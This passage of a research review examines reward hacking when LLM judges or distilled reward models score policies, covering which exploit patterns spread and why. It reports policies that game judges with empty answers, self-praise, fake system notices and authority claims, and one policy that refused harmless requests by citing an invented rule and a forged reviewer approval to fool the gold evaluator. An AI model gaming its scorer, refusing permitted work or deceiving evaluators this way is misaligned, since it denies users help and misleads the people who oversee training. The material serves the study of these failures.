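The last row of the table shows Master-RM-7B, a model trained to reject empty answers. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from Su and colleagues' data, had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each answer. These sentences typically restate the task without solving any of it, so they labelled every one as incorrect and trained the model on them together with the original 160,000 verdicts. The model rejected nearly all of the ten test answers, although none of them appeared in the added data. Its judgment of ordinary answers did not suffer, and its agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect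 agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.91, the same as for Multi-sub RM. This strongly supports the idea that prompted judges fail partly because nobody has trained them to reject empty answers. However, the test used a fixed set of answers, and a policy in training would keep trying other answers.

### Size and the wording of the prompt

Within the Qwen2.5 family, susceptibility varied unevenly with size. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest false-positive rate, but its kappa with GPT-4o was only 0.10, so it was a very poor judge. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

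Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's answer. A capable model's solution usually matches the reference, so the model approves whatever the policy wrote. They noticed Claude 4 doing this occasionally. To test the explanation, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the policy's answer and the reference. The 72-billion-parameter model's false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on grade-school mathematics and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. On open-ended reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is at best partial there.

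The wording of the prompt probably also explains why the two papers seem to contradict each other. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of the worthless answers in one and 1.2% in the other, though the papers also tested different answers. Huang and colleagues' prompt for general-purpose models left out the question and told the model to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. With that prompt, the average rate was 6.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, 3.7% at 7 billion, 2.6% at 32 billion and 1.2% at 72 billion, so it did not rise at the largest sizes. Much of the danger in using a prompted judge may therefore come from its instructions, which a developer can rewrite without training anything.

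### One judge, live and distilled

Multi-sub RM was trained on Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts, so comparing the two bears directly on distillation. The prompted judge accepted 66.8% of the contentless answers and the distilled model accepted 1.1%, so the weakness clearly did not carry over. Part of the gap comes from the distilled model's starting point, Qwen2.5-7B, which accepted only 12.6% before this training. The distilled model also had a somewhat different prompt.

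The labels may explain why. Su and colleagues collected them during a reinforcement learning run in which the 72-billion-parameter model judged the policy's attempts at 40,000 questions. If most of those attempts were genuine, the copy's training data contained few empty answers labelled "yes", and it mainly learned to match final answers to references. This was partly luck, because if that policy had collapsed as Zhao and colleagues' did, the copy would have learned from the labels to accept stock phrases.

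Su and colleagues also trained policies on both rewards, using three algorithms and two kinds of score (a yes or no, and the underlying probability).

| Reward | Mathematics, average of six settings | College subjects, average of six settings |
|---|---|---|
| Live Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 29.2% |
| Distilled 7-billion-parameter copy | 62.3% | 29.1% |

The two rewards produced nearly equal scores, but the gold evaluator was Qwen2.5-72B, the same model as the live judge, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge would have scored higher with the evaluator too. A complete collapse would still have been visible. On the same college questions, this judge accepted Zhao and colleagues' contentless answers 51% of the time on average, and no policy in the comparison scored above 31.2%. The live judge that failed in one run therefore did not fail that way in several others with the same base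 policy, so collapse looks like a risk of using such a judge rather than a certainty.

Another pair of runs suggests that the distilled copy is harder to exploit than the live judge. The collapsed run, which used the live judge, trained on 30,000 questions from a collection called WebInstruct. Su and colleagues trained a policy on 30,000 WebInstruct questions with the distilled copy as the reward, and it scored 44.0%, compared with 33.9% for a rule-based reward. A collapsed policy would have scored around 90% with that evaluator, so this policy apparently did not exploit the copy. The two runs used different algorithms and not exactly the same questions, and each is a single result.

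### Labels and output form

xVerify might seem to represent a different kind of reward from either a prompted judge or a distilled model, but it is largely a distilled judge. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, had GPT-4o label every training answer twice, with two different prompts. People then checked the harder mathematics problems and the cases where the two labels disagreed. With added variations, the training set came to 43,204 examples, drawn from 15 models' answers to 17 collections of questions.

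R1-Distill-Verifier, the verifier that failed, learned from GPT-4o, as xVerify did. Huang and colleagues had the untuned model write assessments of answers to 1,000 problems, kept the roughly 20,000 whose verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's, and fine-tuned the model on them. Their main comparison is therefore between two models that learned from the same judge, so it gives some evidence about the form of the output but very little about prompting versus distillation. Even the evidence about form is confounded, because xVerify also had more varied data, human corrections and a different starting model. Size probably doesn't explain the difference, because the xVerify model with 0.5 billion parameters accepted even fewer worthless answers than the larger one.

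The only prompted judge in Huang and colleagues' training runs, the untuned DeepSeek model, was not exploited. Taken at face value, this result counts against distillation, since the model became exploitable only after training on a judge's verdicts. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the untuned model's flaws, which is plausible because the untuned model accepted 23.6% of isolated symbols. The prompts may also matter. The fine-tuned verifiers' prompt included the question but did not explicitly tell them to reject nonsense. The untuned model's prompt had that instruction but omitted the question, at least in the tests on fixed answers. Some of the harm that Huang and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning could therefore come from the prompt. However, xVerify also received the question and resisted exploitation, so the question alone does not make a verifier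 exploitable.

Setting the training runs side by side shows that neither property settles the outcome.

| | Decision only | Assessment first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Qwen2.5-72B: collapse in the run of Zhao and colleagues, none visible in those of Su and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B: no exploitation found |
| Trained on a judge's verdicts | xVerify-3B: no exploitation found; Multi-sub RM: no collapse visible | R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B: exploitation after 200 to 450 steps |

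The run with Qwen2.5-72B collapsed even though the model wrote no intermediate text, which is evidence against Huang and colleagues' first reason, that such text is the main weakness. Adding the text also had no consistent effect. When Zhao and colleagues let judges reason and took the majority of five verdicts, the average false-positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The second reason fits better, because the verifiers that held up in both the tests and the training runs had learned from labels with the decision itself as the target. However, general-verifier, which is fine-tuned and writes assessments, raised accuracy on both mathematics datasets and on science, so a generative verifier doesn't have to fail within a run of this length.

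### The reference answer

All these judges had a reference answer and had to decide whether another answer matched it, which ought to make an empty answer easy to reject. A judge of essays or advice has no reference and must assess quality directly. Su and colleagues consider checking without a reference much harder, comparable to finding the first mistake in a solution. Judges that make matching errors even when given the correct answer may well be easier to mislead without it.

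Open-ended tasks, however, are usually scored on a scale, such as 1 to 10. A judge can then give a stock phrase a 1 and a weak essay a 4, so training does not favour the phrase. A sudden collapse into a single empty answer is therefore less likely than a gradual drift towards whatever the judge overrates. The remedy that worked for verifiers is also harder to apply, because it needs many examples with clear right or wrong labels, and for an essay that label is itself a judge's opinion.

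## What exploiting outputs look like and which ones a policy finds first

A judge's error affects training only if the policy writes text that triggers it. For example, if a judge accepts a certain symbol as a correct answer, a policy that never writes the symbol won't exploit that error. How soon a policy exploits a prompted judge or a distilled reward model therefore depends on both what the policy tends to write and which outputs the judge or reward model scores too highly.

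### Patterns reported against judges

The strongest evidence from training is for empty answers, which two policies learned to give without anyone planting the habit. Zhao and colleagues' policy wrote an opener that announces reasoning and then stopped, and Huang and colleagues' policy wrote single symbols and random characters.

Policies also learn to praise their own answers. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained policies on science questions with Qwen3-32B as a live judge, which checked each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that question. They compared a policy first fine-tuned on complete answers from a larger model that could see the rubric with one that first wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's token probabilities on them. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the fine-tuned policy's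 answers for mentioning the rubric or vouching for their own quality, compared with 1.7% of the other policy's. One answer claimed to be at least 7,000 words long, to contain a full derivation and to meet the criteria, and the judge gave it full marks for the derivation even though it didn't provide one.

The same judge then regraded the flagged answers, with an added instruction to give no credit for such claims alone. The fine-tuned policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other policy's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. A better prompt was therefore enough to detect most of the exploitation afterwards, although a policy trained against that prompt might have found a different exploit.

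The evidence for flattery of the judge itself is much weaker. The static tests by Huang and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues didn't include it among their kinds of worthless answer. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) mention that earlier systems trained on rubrics developed a flattering tone, but they don't say whether it was aimed at the judge or the user. No controlled experiment seems to have shown a policy learning to compliment an unmodified judge.

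Other patterns target the verdict directly. Some imitate the line in which a judge gives its final verdict, sometimes in another language or wrapped in markup. Others make false claims of authority, such as a fake system notice, a statement that advanced methods have confirmed the answer, or the invented rule that Liu and colleagues' policy cited. Most of the evidence that mathematics verifiers accept such text comes from static tests. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) did see policies exploit claims of authority in training, but only after planting such claims in the starting policy.

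Stuffing an answer with terms the judge favours has worked against an unmodified judge, though no weights were trained. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its score on document review. A judge compared the agent's reasons for flagging a clause with a human reviewer's. The program made the agent wrap its reasons in boilerplate full of the terms the judge favoured, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects.

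An exploit can work without a trick phrase. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) examined 53,447 cases from training in which a rubric judge gave credit that three stronger models unanimously refused. In 36.0% of them the answer met only part of a criterion, in 34.6% the judge credited something the answer left unstated, and in 29.4% the answer was merely related or on topic. These proportions barely changed during training, so the policies were gaining more credit from the same kinds of leniency. When GPT-4o-mini judged answers to medical questions, the share of newly earned credits that the stronger models rejected grew from 39% to 65%.

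### Patterns reported against reward models

Policies tend to exploit scalar reward models through habits of style rather than claims about the answer. Baldo and colleagues' counselling policy came to open about 60% of its replies with the same word. Length is the classic example, but it isn't unique to reward models. Lee and colleagues' live judge and the reward model distilled from it both seem to have encouraged longer summaries.

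There is less evidence for formatting. Wang, Hao and colleagues got a policy to adopt a rigid three-part structure, but they gave it an explicit bonus for doing so, and they used a judge as the reward.

| Pattern | Seen in training | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Empty symbols, random characters and openers | yes, without planting | static tests |
| Praise of the answer itself | yes, in the runs of Wang, Shi and colleagues | planted bonus |
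| Praise of the judge | second-hand reports of a flattering tone | none from controlled tests |
| Text that announces a verdict | no clear case without planting | static tests |
| False authority | yes, after planting | static tests |
| The judge's favoured vocabulary | only with a planted bonus | optimization of instructions |
| Partial, implied or merely on-topic content | yes, in the runs of Mahmoud and colleagues | |
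| Length | yes, with both kinds of reward | |
| Stock openings | yes, with a reward model | |
| Rigid formatting | only with a planted bonus | |

The difference between judges and reward models in this list may come mostly from the tasks. Nearly all the empty answers come from questions with a reference answer and a yes-or-no verdict, while the stylistic habits come from writing and advice tasks. A reward model for mathematics might fail on symbols, and a judge of essays might well reward length.

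### Propensity and exposure

A static test measures how often a judge accepts a pattern, but not how often the policy writes it. Lyu and colleagues argue that the speed of exploitation depends on both. They call the rate at which the starting policy produces a pattern its propensity, p. If training scores N outputs per step, the judge initially rewards an average of

N × p × FPR

outputs of that pattern per step, where FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for the pattern. This is its exposure. GRPO can reinforce only what the policy samples and the judge rewards, so they predicted that a policy would first exploit the pattern with the highest exposure.

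Suppose training scores 256 outputs per step, as theirs did. A rare pattern with a propensity of 1% and a false-positive rate of 90% earns 256 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 2.3 rewards per step. A common pattern with a propensity of 4% and a false-positive rate of 30% earns 3.1. If exposure determines the order, the policy should exploit the common pattern first, even though its false-positive rate is a third as high.

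The idea was hard to test because the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote any of the 14 families of patterns they studied. Only 19 of 174,760 outputs belonged to one, so even a judge that accepted them all would have given fewer than 0.03 rewards per step. They therefore planted the patterns, which they call seeding, by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers with some replaced by patterns. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these doses across three versions of the policy so that every family had each dose once, regardless of how the judge scored it. After fine-tuning, they sampled 4,000 outputs from each set of problems to measure how often the policy actually produced each family, and they recorded the exposures before training.

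Lyu and colleagues did 36 main training runs of 300 GRPO steps each, with no KL penalty. In 24 runs, four core judges each scored three seeded policies on two sets of problems. Another nine runs tested three further judges on the harder set, and the last three used a policy without seeding. The judge provided the only reward. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 evaluation problems twice, and an answer key identified the wrong answers. They tracked the share of outputs that contained a given pattern, were wrong and passed the judge, and counted the pattern as exploited once that share had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

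### Which pattern won

Twelve of the main runs ended in exploitation. In all twelve, the first exploited pattern had the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs it had neither, so neither factor alone would have identified it.

Exposure's advantage looks smaller for distinguishing exploited patterns from the many that never spread. In the core runs, exposure ranked the exploited pattern above the unexploited one in 97.4% of random pairs, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate and 84.7% for propensity. A static test of the judge therefore already excludes most harmless patterns, but it is less useful for choosing among the dangerous ones.

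Exposure also predicted the timing fairly well. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread in any main run, and exploitation began at roughly step 280 divided by the exposure. A pattern that earns twice as many rewards at the start therefore starts to spread in about half the time. The fitted formula predicts that the common pattern in the example starts to spread at about step 89 and the rare one at about step 119. However, the formula's 90% window extends to nearly double the predicted step, so the order is far from certain.

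The same account may explain why a policy in Huang and colleagues' experiments exploited R1-Distill-Verifier but not the untuned DeepSeek model it was built from. On Lyu and colleagues' problems, the fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone symbol 63% of the time, against 13% for the untuned model, and a reasoning opener 61% of the time, against 37%. With identical starting policies, the fine-tuned verifier failed in all three runs on hard problems and the untuned model failed in one. Yet the fine-tuned verifier judged the policy's ordinary answers more accurately (97.9% against 93.3%). Here, training on a judge's verdicts raised accuracy and sped up exploitation, though the two models had different prompts, as they did in Huang and colleagues' tests.

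xVerify, which learned from the same kind of labels but outputs only a decision, accepted no planted string on more than 0.4% of problems. A pattern that made up 4% of outputs would then earn only 0.04 rewards per step, and no policy exploited it.

### Runs with fewer planted patterns

Planted text made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far from normal practice. Six further runs had only two planted patterns each, which together appeared in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Lyu and colleagues chose the pairs so that exposure favored one pattern and a single factor favored the other, and they committed to a predicted winner and a range of steps before training.

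| Judge | Planted patterns | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Onset in the two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim of authority | 2.1–2.2% | 61% | 3.3–3.4 | steps 60 and 50 |
| | bare claim of correctness | 0.4–0.6% | 90% | 0.9–1.4 | none; step 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | lone symbol | 2.5–2.6% | 69% | 4.3–4.6 | steps 40 and 40 |
| | reasoning opener | 0.6–0.7% | 86% | 1.2–1.5 | steps 50 and 170 |
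| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | bare claim of correctness | 1.4–1.6% | 90% | 3.2–3.7 | steps 60 and 50 |
| | fake system notice | 1.9–2.0% | 30% | 1.4–1.6 | none |

Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in all six runs. Every onset fell within the predicted range but came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. The test was also selective, because Lyu and colleagues trained only policies whose measured propensities kept the disagreement clear, and they dropped another pair of patterns that failed this check.

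In three of these runs, the other pattern, which the judge accepted more often, appeared later and had replaced the winner by step 300. At the start, most outputs are ordinary attempts, and the judge rejects many of them, so either pattern does better than average. Once the winner fills most of a group, the average approaches the winner's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still gain. Exposure therefore predicts when exploitation starts, while the false-positive rate has more influence on which exploit remains at the end.

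### Blocking a known exploit

To test what happens when a developer blocks an exploit, Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted the winner in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. When they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, the original winner still won. When they blocked the original winner, another pattern took its place, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later. This agrees with Baldo and colleagues' experience that a policy finds new exploits after developers correct the old ones.

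The fourth prediction was wrong. Exposure favoured a fake system notice, but a claim of authority spread instead. The judge accepted the notice 30% of the time, compared with 26% for all outputs, so writing it hardly improved the policy's chances and the notice never spread.

### Audits of larger judges

Lyu and colleagues also audited two larger judges released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone symbol on 84.7% of problems, but a reasoning opener on only 3.2% and a fake system notice on 0.6%. They predicted that the policy planted with the symbol at the lowest dose would not exploit this judge, and it did not. Qwen3.8-27B accepted the opener on 1.5% of problems, a one-word verdict on 0.4%, and no other planted string. Its exposure would have stayed below 0.17 even at the highest propensities measured for those two patterns, so they did not train against it.

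A nearly clean audit can hide one serious weakness, especially when it reports averages. Qwen2.5-7B had an average false-positive rate of 3.7% in Huang and colleagues' tests, but with the same prompt template it accepted Lyu and colleagues' lone symbol 69% of the time. Individual strings differed from their family's average by up to 67 points, so an audit needs to test the strings that the policy writes.

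### The effect of hard prompts

Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the starting policy solved about 17% of the time. On easy problems, which it solved 76% of the time, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread. In 7 of the 12 pairs of core runs that differed only in the problem set, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard set.

GRPO's advantage explains much of the difference. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight outputs in a group, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The mean reward is q, and the sample variance is 8q(1 − q)/7. An accepted output therefore has an advantage of

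(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

(For a single accepted output this gives about 2.5 instead of √7, because the sample variance divides by seven rather than eight.) The advantage is 1.87 at q = 0.2, typical of the hard problems, and 0.70 at q = 0.64, typical of the easy ones, so each rewarded exploit counts about 2.7 times as much on hard problems. Dividing by the standard deviation explains only part of this difference, since without it the advantages would still be 0.80 and 0.36.

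Exposure also ignores the outputs of a pattern that the judge rejects. A rejected output has an advantage of −√(7q/(8(1 − q))), which is −0.47 on the hard problems and −1.25 on the easy ones. Averaged over accepted and rejected outputs, a pattern's advantage is

√(7/8) × (FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

It is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts outputs in general. This is a version of the earlier condition that a policy gains from a worthless answer when the judge is more likely to accept it than an honest attempt. This condition changes the prediction for the two patterns in the example.

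| | Rare pattern | Common pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity and false-positive rate | 1% and 90% | 4% and 30% |
| Outputs per step | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Exposure | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Average advantage at q = 0.2 | 1.64 | 0.23 |
| Total advantage per step at q = 0.2 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Average advantage at q = 0.64 | 0.51 | −0.66 |
| Total advantage per step at q = 0.64 | 1.3 | −6.8 |

On hard problems the common pattern receives more rewards, but the rare one gets the stronger net push. The two measures rank the patterns differently here whenever q is above 0.1. On easy problems training would suppress the common pattern altogether. Lyu and colleagues calculated a score of this kind as a secondary analysis, and it also ranked every winner first in the main runs and the runs with two patterns. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did (99.3% against 97.4%), mostly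 because it ranked the patterns that stayed flat on easy problems lower. It is probably the better guide when a judge accepts a pattern only slightly more often than ordinary outputs.

Easy problems may only delay exploitation. The rare pattern still has a positive advantage at q = 0.64, so it could spread in a run much longer than 300 steps. The two problem sets also came from different sources, and no run compared hard and easy problems from the same source.

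### Open-ended tasks with rubric judges

Wang, Hao and colleagues studied when exploitation happens on instructions and health questions, where there is no reference answer to match. They trained a Qwen3-4B policy with GRPO, and Qwen3.5-27B judged its answers against rubrics. To know exactly what the policy was exploiting, they planted a flaw in the reward. A second judge added 0.5 to the score when it found one specific feature, such as particular words or explicit self-praise. They used the rubric score without this bonus as the gold evaluator.

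They also checked whether each feature was associated with successful answers early in training. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, so a value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers.

| Rewarded feature | Onset, instructions | Odds ratio | Onset, health | Odds ratio |
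|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | step 116 | 1.09 | step 91 | 0.91 |
| Blessing phrases | none | | step 68 | 1.02 |
| Rigid format | step 301 | 0.86 | none | |
| Self-praise | step 478 | 0.53 | step 460 | 0.57 |

The bonus was the same in all eight settings, but the policy began exploiting it anywhere from step 68 to step 478 in six of them and never did in the other two. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the features in those two settings were too rare for the policy to discover, as a low propensity would predict. Among the other six, features that accompanied good answers generally spread sooner, presumably because training reinforced them along with the answers. This pattern is suggestive, but it rests on six runs, and the feature with the highest odds ratio was not the first to spread.

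Exposure is measured on the starting policy, so it misses how legitimate rewards can make a feature more or less common before the policy exploits it. The odds ratio doesn't show how often the feature occurs, so a good forecast would probably need both measures.

Once exploitation had begun, most features' share of outputs rose by at least 40 percentage points in 100 steps, but the rigid format spread much more slowly. When Wang, Hao and colleagues asked the starting policy to produce each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A larger bonus did not speed up the format's spread much, since it took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring outputs whether the bonus was 0.3 or 1.0.

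Self-praise was the slowest feature to take hold in these runs, but it appeared in most outputs of Wang, Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned policy by step 600 without any bonus. Fine-tuning may explain the difference. The larger model was told to maximize the rubric score, so its answers may have included claims of compliance, and a policy that copied them would have been more likely to praise itself from the start. In a separate run without those instructions, the policy exploited the judge with outlines that lacked the required content. If this explanation is right, ordinary training data can introduce an exploit by accident, much as Lyu and colleagues introduced theirs on purpose.

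### Limits of the account

The strongest evidence for exposure comes from one policy of 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The 12 exploited main runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not fully independent. The direct test of propensity was inconclusive (p = 0.056), although exploitation increased with dose in the core runs, from no cases at 0.3% to two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%.

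Most importantly, the policy had to learn the patterns before training. None of the three control runs without this seeding led to exploitation, although they used the judge easiest to fool. Exposure can therefore predict which of several available patterns a policy will exploit, but it hasn't been shown to predict how a policy comes to write a pattern it hardly ever wrote before. The policies of Huang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues came to write such patterns without seeding. They were larger, and Huang and colleagues scored 8,192 outputs per step. At the natural propensity Lyu and colleagues measured, a batch of that size would contain about 0.9 worthless outputs on average, compared with about 0.03 at Lyu and colleagues' batch size. Larger batches offer more chances to find rare exploits, though each output then counts for less in the update.

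The 14 families also cover only part of exploitation. Lyu and colleagues' detectors ignored any output with real mathematical work, so they did not count fluent wrong solutions. They would also miss any pattern that nobody had listed in advance.

### Scalar reward models

A scalar reward model has no acceptance rate, so exposure doesn't carry over directly. The average advantage does, at least in form. If outputs with a certain pattern have an average score of s, and ordinary outputs to the same prompts have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the push towards the pattern in each step is approximately

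N × p × (s − μ) / σ.

With rewards of 0 and 1, this reduces to the formula for judges, apart from the small correction for group size. If the reward model scores an empty answer below a failed attempt, the push for the empty answer is negative. A slight preference for a common style can produce a strong push if the other outputs have similar scores.

Wahi (2026) argues on theoretical grounds, in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, that an error in any scorer does harm only if the optimizer can reach outputs that the error places above better ones. For example, adding the same constant to every correct score makes all the scores wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged. This may be why *Rent-Seeking Language Models* did not find that policies from the reward model's own family exploited it faster, since a bonus shared by all of a policy's outputs doesn't change which of them score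 highest.

A policy doesn't have to discover features like length, because every output already has them to some degree. If longer outputs tend to score higher than shorter ones for the same prompt, average length starts growing as soon as training begins, at a rate that depends on how much length varies and how strongly the score rises with it. Exploitation would then appear as a gradual drift with no clear onset. No one seems to have tested whether measurements of these quantities before training predict which habits a policy will develop against a scalar reward model.

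If the account carries over, distillation should help with the patterns the starting policy produces most often, because the distilled model's labels usually come from that policy's outputs and cover those patterns best. Where the judge labelled them correctly, the distilled model should rarely overrate them, and outdated labels would matter only once training had made rarer text more common. A prompted judge isn't trained on such labels, so it may overrate a common pattern from the first step.

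## Whether reasoning before the verdict slows exploitation

A judge that reasons in writing before scoring may notice that an answer is empty or contains a false claim. But the answer can also mislead the judge as it reasons, which is why Huang and colleagues suspected that generative verifiers are easier to exploit. On static tests, reasoning judges usually agree more closely with the reference labels than score-only judges do. Two studies that trained policies on both kinds of judge for open-ended tasks reached opposite results. Liu and colleagues found that policies exploited every score-only judge, while policies trained on the larger reasoning judges kept improving according to the gold evaluator. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that score-only judges usually produced the better policies.

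### The comparison on general instructions

Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, grade about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The answers came from a variety of models and covered many kinds of instruction. Score-only judges, built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict the grade directly. Reasoning judges first learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning along with its grade. They then went through GRPO with the reward

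1 − (ŝ − s)²/81,

where s is gpt-oss-120b's grade and ŝ is the judge's. Being wrong by one grade costs about 0.01, and being wrong by nine costs the whole reward. This second stage mainly fixed formatting, cutting the share of malformed outputs from between 5% and 10% to under 1%.

Three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, were trained for up to 1,200 GRPO steps on instructions the judges had not seen. The gold evaluator, gpt-oss-120b, graded their answers to 1,000 further instructions.

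Most policies trained on score-only judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Their grades from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then dropped severely, whatever the judge's size, though larger judges delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak. A KL penalty on the Llama policy, at four weights from 0.001 to 0.1, did not stop the policy from exploiting the 14-billion-parameter judge. Giving that judge a rubric for each instruction, written by gpt-oss-120b, did not stop it either.

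Policies trained on the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters also came close to the maximum reward, but their grades from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained on the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, declined under the gold evaluator, though they peaked higher and declined less severely than policies trained on the score-only judge of the same size.

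### What the late gain was

The Llama policy trained on the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge learned to deceive the gold evaluator. Liu and colleagues found that it refused harmless requests, then added a marker suggesting that its answer had ended. Next it wrote what looked like a reviewer's note approving the refusal, and made up a rule that forbade exactly what the user had asked for. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs by hand and found the same strategy throughout.

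In the example Liu and colleagues published, the user asked for a short essay on personal habits, and the answer refused, citing an invented rule. In its written reasoning, gpt-oss-120b accepted the rule as real, concluded that refusing was correct, found nothing manipulative and gave the answer a 9. The grading prompt already marked where the answer began and ended. It also called for very low scores for manipulative answers, which had appeared in preliminary runs. Liu and colleagues then rewrote the prompt to target this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. In the runs of Wang, Shi and colleagues, by contrast, an added instruction was enough to expose most of the self-praise.

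The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 was the judge for Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, between DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts, close to the much larger Qwen3-32B. The policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses, so this result doesn't show that the strategy would fool judges from other developers.

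### A gold evaluator that shares the reward's errors

An experimenter normally detects exploitation by watching the reward and the gold score move apart. This fails if both make the same mistake. As before, let T be true quality, J the labeller's score and M the score of the model trained on its labels. Split the errors into a part c that both share and the parts m and j that belong to each alone:

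M = T + c + m and J = T + c + j.

The gap between reward and gold score is then

M − J = m − j,

and c has dropped out. A policy that finds outputs with a large c raises both scores together, so the experiment records an improvement even if T is falling.

This suggests a plausible reading of Liu and colleagues' results. Policies exploited the score-only judges through m, the errors of the copy, which gpt-oss-120b could detect. The reasoning judges had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b, so they made fewer errors of their own but accepted the same false arguments, and the policy exploited these shared errors, c, instead. On this reading, the sharp rise after step 700 is when exploitation began, although it looks like success on the graph. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often the refusals appeared at each step, so this starting point is an inference, and the slower gain before it may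 have been genuine.

The finding is also relevant to prompted judges, because gpt-oss-120b is one. If it had been the live judge, it would have rewarded these refusals. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy on it directly, so their experiment doesn't show how soon a policy would have started producing them. With the distilled judges, the sharp rise came only after at least 700,000 outputs, whereas Zhao and colleagues' entire collapsed run had about 120,000. The tasks are very different, but the comparison suggests that a run can be far too short to reveal a judge's worst weakness.

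An answer key avoids the problem because persuasive wording cannot change which answers it marks correct. In one of Wang's settings, the judge's acceptance rate on held-out answers rose from 57% to 91% while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, but simple checks such as counting refusals or having a person read a few dozen answers would have exposed the Llama policy.

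### Which part of the reasoning mattered

Liu and colleagues varied how the judges learned to reason. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

| Judge | Source of its reasoning | Agreement | Gold score in policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, score-only | none | 0.878 | rose, then fell |
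| 14B, score-only, with rubrics | none | 0.897 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 0.859 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 0.893 | kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning | GRPO on grades alone | 0.851 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning | GRPO on grades alone | 0.860 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning | gpt-oss-120b, medium effort | 0.860 | stronger than with low effort, weaker than with high |
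| 8B, reasoning | gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 0.799 | severe exploitation |

Agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers does not explain which judges resisted exploitation. The score-only judge with rubrics agreed with it more closely than any reasoning judge did, but policies still exploited that judge.

Writing out reasoning doesn't explain the successful judges' results either. The judges that skipped the distillation stage also reasoned before grading, and at 4 billion parameters their agreement was less than 0.01 below that of the distilled judges. Yet policies exploited them in much the same way as the score-only judges. Unlike them, the successful judges had learned to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. This may simply be richer training, since each example contained hundreds of tokens of argument as well as a single-digit score.

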